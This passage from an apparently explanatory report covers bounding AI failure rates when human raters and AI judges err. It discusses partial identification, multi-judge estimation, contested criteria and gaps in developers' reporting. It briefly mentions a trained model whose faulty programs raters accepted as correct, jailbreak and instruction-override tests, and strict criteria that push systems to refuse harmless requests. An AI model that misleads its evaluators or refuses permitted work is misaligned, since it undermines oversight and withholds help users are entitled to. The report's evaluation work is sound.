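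### Reporting a range

Economists call a quantity partially identified when even unlimited data would narrow it only to a range. Horowitz and Manski (1992), in *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data*, derived such ranges for data in which at most a share λ of the entries is wrong. If Q is the observed rate, the true rate is in one of these ranges, cut off at 0% and 100%:

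- from Q − λ to Q + λ, if the errors can occur anywhere
- from (Q − λ)/(1 − λ) to Q/(1 − λ), if errors are equally likely whatever the correct label is

If the observed rate is 0.1% and up to 1% of labels are wrong, the upper end is 1.1% in the first case and 0.101% in the second. The second case would apply if, for example, a software fault overwrote a random 1% of the labels, because the fault would erase only about 1% of the failures. The first case covers tired or misled raters, whose mistakes can be concentrated on the failures that are hardest to see.

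Horowitz and Manski cite an estimate from the statistics literature that gross errors usually make up 1% to 10% of routine data. Even the low end is ten times a failure limit of 0.1%. They argue that when data can only bound a quantity, researchers should estimate the bounds instead of a single value.

Stronger assumptions narrow the range but make the conclusions less believable. Manski (2003) calls this trade-off the Law of Decreasing Credibility in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*. A tester can publish results under several assumptions and let readers choose the strongest one they accept. The table does this for two results, an interval of 0.5% to 1.5% for the reference rate and a test in which raters found no failures in 3,000 outputs.

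| Raters catch at least | Upper end of the interval | Bound after no failures in 3,000 | Who could justify the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of failures | 1.5% | 0.10% | A tester whose criterion a program can check completely, such as whether an output contains a certain password |
| 90% | 1.7% | 0.11% | A tester whose raters caught all of 29 planted failures |
| 75% | 2.0% | 0.13% | A tester of toxic language with raters like those described below |
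| 50% | 3.0% | 0.20% | A tester whose raters do as well as the lawyers in two studies of document review, who found 59% and 50% on average |
| 30% | 5.0% | 0.33% | A tester with hurried raters and persuasive outputs, as in the reading task of Wen and colleagues |
| No minimum | 100% | 100% | Anyone |

Raters who catch 90% of failures would catch all 29 planted ones slightly less than 5% of the time. This 5% risk adds to the 5% risk in the bound on the reference rate, so the 0.11% bound holds with only 90% confidence. For 95% confidence overall, the tester can use 97.5% for each part, which raises the bound to 0.14%. The planted failures must also be at least as hard to spot as real ones.

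The 75% row is based on 1,000 responses analysed in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026). Three human raters flagged 79%, 86% and 85% of the responses that experts ultimately judged toxic. They also flagged 7% to 20% of the other responses, so they would be very unlikely to pass 3,000 outputs in a row, even from a perfect system.

### Several judges and no reference labels

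Agreement among judges can't replace reference labels without further assumptions. Suppose ten judges all flag the same 2% of outputs. They may be reacting to something unrelated to failure, such as an unusual format, in which case they flag 2% of failures and 2% of everything else. The labels would then look the same whether the system fails 1% or 90% of the time. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer prove that a 95% confidence interval based only on such labels would have to run from 0% to 100% in at least 90% of tests. Assuming that judges flag failures at least as often as other outputs doesn't help, because the two rates could still be equal.

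Limits on each judge's error rates do help:

(flagged rate − highest plausible FPR) / (1 − highest plausible FPR) ≤ failure rate ≤ flagged rate / lowest plausible TPR

Each judge gives one range that must contain the true failure rate, so the tester can report where the ranges overlap. This holds even if the judges share all their mistakes.

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer applied this to three judges of the toxic responses, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2. They used the expert labels to set limits on the judges' error rates, with an allowance for sampling error. The ranges overlapped from 46.8% to 74.4%, and the true rate was 65.0%. GPT-4 alone determined both ends, so the other two judges did not narrow the range.

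They also show that testers should keep each judge's labels. With only the number of judges that flagged each response, the range would have been 30.8% to 78.8%. Only these counts were available for a further 28,194 responses, and the range for those was 55.4% to 100%, even without allowing for sampling error in the judges' error rates.

Without any reference labels, testers need a stronger assumption to get a single estimate, usually the Dawid–Skene assumption that judges' mistakes are independent given the true label. Three judges can produce eight patterns of flags and passes. The patterns' shares add up to 100%, so they provide seven separate numbers to estimate the seven unknowns (the failure rate, three TPRs and three FPRs). Two judges would provide only three numbers for five unknowns. Testers must also assume that the judges are better than chance, because the data would fit equally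 well with failures and non-failures swapped.

*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) relaxes the independence assumption. The method, designed for social scientists, allows judges to share a source of error if the data record it. For example, all the judges may do worse on long or complicated texts, as long as their mistakes are independent among texts with the same true label and similar features. Egami and Shin suggest using models from different families and varying the prompts at random. With more than three judges, the tester can check statistically whether the assumption fits the data. Egami and Shin describe the method as complementary to PPI, which assumes nothing about the judges' errors but requires trusted labels.

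However, no such check can reveal failures that look like ordinary outputs to every judge. The labels can fit the independence assumption perfectly while the estimated failure rate is too low, as in the earlier example of three raters who all missed the same failures. Adding a fourth judge who also misses them would seem to confirm the low estimate.

Comparing systems is easier than estimating their failure rates, but only when the labels are pass-or-fail. Vossler and colleagues show that with three or more score levels, judges' scores alone may not determine how the systems rank, no matter how much data the tester collects.

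### When people disagree about the criterion

When a criterion is contested, it may be unclear which true rate the range should contain. Suppose ten raters each label the same 1,000 outputs. Nobody objects to 945 of them, two raters object to 40, six object to 10, and all ten object to 5.

| Rate reported | Result |
|---|---|
| Outputs to which at least one rater objects | 5.5% |
| Outputs to which most raters object | 1.5% |
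| Outputs to which all raters object | 0.5% |
| Average share of raters who object to an output | 1.9% |

If people can write down what they disagree about, such as whether partial help with a crime is a failure, the tester can report a separate rate for each criterion, and readers can use the one they prefer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does something similar by reporting separate scores for users under 18, for whom OpenAI's policies are stricter on subjects such as sexual content and eating disorders. Reporting several rates requires extra labelling and can tempt developers to publicise the lowest one. They can avoid this by deciding before the test which criterion a release limit applies to.

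Some disagreements, such as whether a joke is demeaning, are hard to settle with rules. In these cases, reporting the share of raters who object to each output preserves minority views that a majority vote would erase, including the objections to 40 outputs in the example. The average share alone isn't enough, because 1.9% could mean that everyone objects to 19 outputs in 1,000 or that one rater in ten objects to 190 of them. Testers should therefore publish the full distribution and describe the raters, since another group might object to different outputs.

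A third option is to use a strict criterion, such as counting any objection as a failure. An upper bound on the failure rate under that criterion also holds for every more lenient one, so readers who disagree about the definition can use the same number. This works only if the strict criterion includes everything the others count as failures. The phrase-matching rule for jailbreaks, for example, seemed very strict but missed some answers that a model judge counted as harmful.

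A strict criterion can also encourage developers to make a system refuse harmless requests. OpenAI measures unnecessary refusals as well as unsafe responses, which should reveal this. Strict criteria are most useful when systems rarely break them. If a system breaks a strict criterion 5.5% of the time, that rate can't show that the system meets a 0.1% limit on serious harm, even if it does meet it.

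### Failures that raters cannot recognise

Even careful experts miss some failures. A long proof may have a gap that nobody notices, or a program may corrupt data only under a rare combination of settings. The raters' TPR for such failures is close to zero, and adding raters with the same training would hardly raise it.

Audits don't solve this problem if they rely on the same people. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) presents a method for limiting the probability of failures that testing has not revealed. With an imperfect labeller, its guarantee holds only if every real failure has some minimum chance of being checked against the truth. A second reading by someone who can't see the flaw doesn't meet this condition.

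Executable checks can reveal failures that people miss. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, raters accepted nearly half of the trained model's programs that failed the researchers' tests. If these raters had supplied the reference labels and had rejected no correct programs, the model's measured failure rate would have been about half the true rate. In Fiedler's biology test, an answer key also showed how badly the judges had graded one model's answers.

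If a set of tests is correct, a program that fails any of them has a fault, but a program that passes them all may still have faults that the test writers did not anticipate. The share of programs that fail is therefore a lower bound on the failure rate, and an upper bound requires an assumption about the faults that the tests miss.

Later outcomes, such as whether a patient returned to hospital or a program crashed in use, can reveal faults that nobody tested for. But they arrive after the release decision, and they help only if someone notices the harm and traces it to the system. Testers could also have a model point out possible flaws for raters to check. Raters then don't have to find every flaw themselves, but the model may miss the same failures it would miss as a judge. To measure the benefit, testers could ask specialists to plant subtle flaws and compare how many the raters catch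 with and without the model's help.

### Current reporting practice

Developers' published results often lack the numbers needed for these calculations. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI's main safety measure is the share of responses and actions that its policies don't disallow. The card gives 95% confidence intervals for a fixed set of jailbreak attempts. For attackers that adapt over several turns, OpenAI scores responses by whether they could meaningfully help with a harmful request. The sections on these tests don't give the graders' true or false positive rates. OpenAI warns that scores from different cards are generally not comparable because its graders and policies change.

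Unreported grader error rates matter most when results are nearly perfect. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.99% of attempts to override higher-priority instructions, so its measured failure rate was 0.01%. If the grader missed failures in another 0.1% of attempts, the true failure rate could be 0.11%, eleven times the measured rate.

Google DeepMind reports the automated safety results for Gemini 3.1 Pro as percentage-point changes from an earlier model, and does the same in its *Gemini 3.7 Flash* model card. Readers can't work out how often a model fails from the change alone. Even if the judge's error rates are the same on both models, readers would need its Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) to recover the true change.

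Official guidance recommends more checking than these results show. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a guideline for independent evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. It tells evaluators to validate judges against human judgments on a representative sample, check for bias, keep the judges' logs and report uncertainty. It also suggests considering several judges and prediction-powered inference. However, it doesn't call for publishing the judge's true and false positive rates, and it excludes tests of safeguards and of how likely models are to misbehave, which produce many safety failure rates.

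In Fiedler's biology test, the same judges rejected far more of one model's correct answers than of the other's. This contradicts another claim in the guideline, that using the same scoring criteria and graders ensures that a comparison reflects the outputs and not differences in how they are judged.

Research papers often omit even basic estimates of uncertainty. Arawjo cites a review of more than 400 published benchmark papers, of which only 16% reported any statistics. Proposed guidelines from the US standards institute NIST and the Canadian AI Safety Institute recommend confidence intervals and a way to reduce judges' errors, but Arawjo notes that such guidelines often don't specify which methods to use.

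### What a complete report would contain

With the following information, readers could recalculate a bound under their own assumptions:

1. The exact failure criterion, the unit of counting and, if there are several criteria, the one that the release limit applies to.
2. The distribution of inputs, the sampling method and the number of outputs, including any that nobody graded.
3. Who supplied the reference labels, how much time and information they had, whether they saw the judge's labels, and how they settled disagreements.
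4. The judge's version, prompt and threshold, with the numbers of caught failures, missed failures, false alarms and correct passes in the calibration set for each system tested. An agreement rate can't replace these four counts.
5. How many unflagged outputs people read, how they chose them, and how many failures they found.
6. An upper bound on the reference rate, followed by the bounds that result from different assumptions about the raters' TPR, with the evidence for each assumption.
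7. The kinds of failure that the raters probably couldn't recognise, and any tests or later outcomes that could reveal them.

A developer could still state the main result briefly. It could report, for example, that raters caught all 29 failures that testers had planted among 3,000 random outputs and found no others. The system's failure rate is therefore at most 0.14% with 95% confidence, provided that real failures are no harder to recognise than the planted ones.
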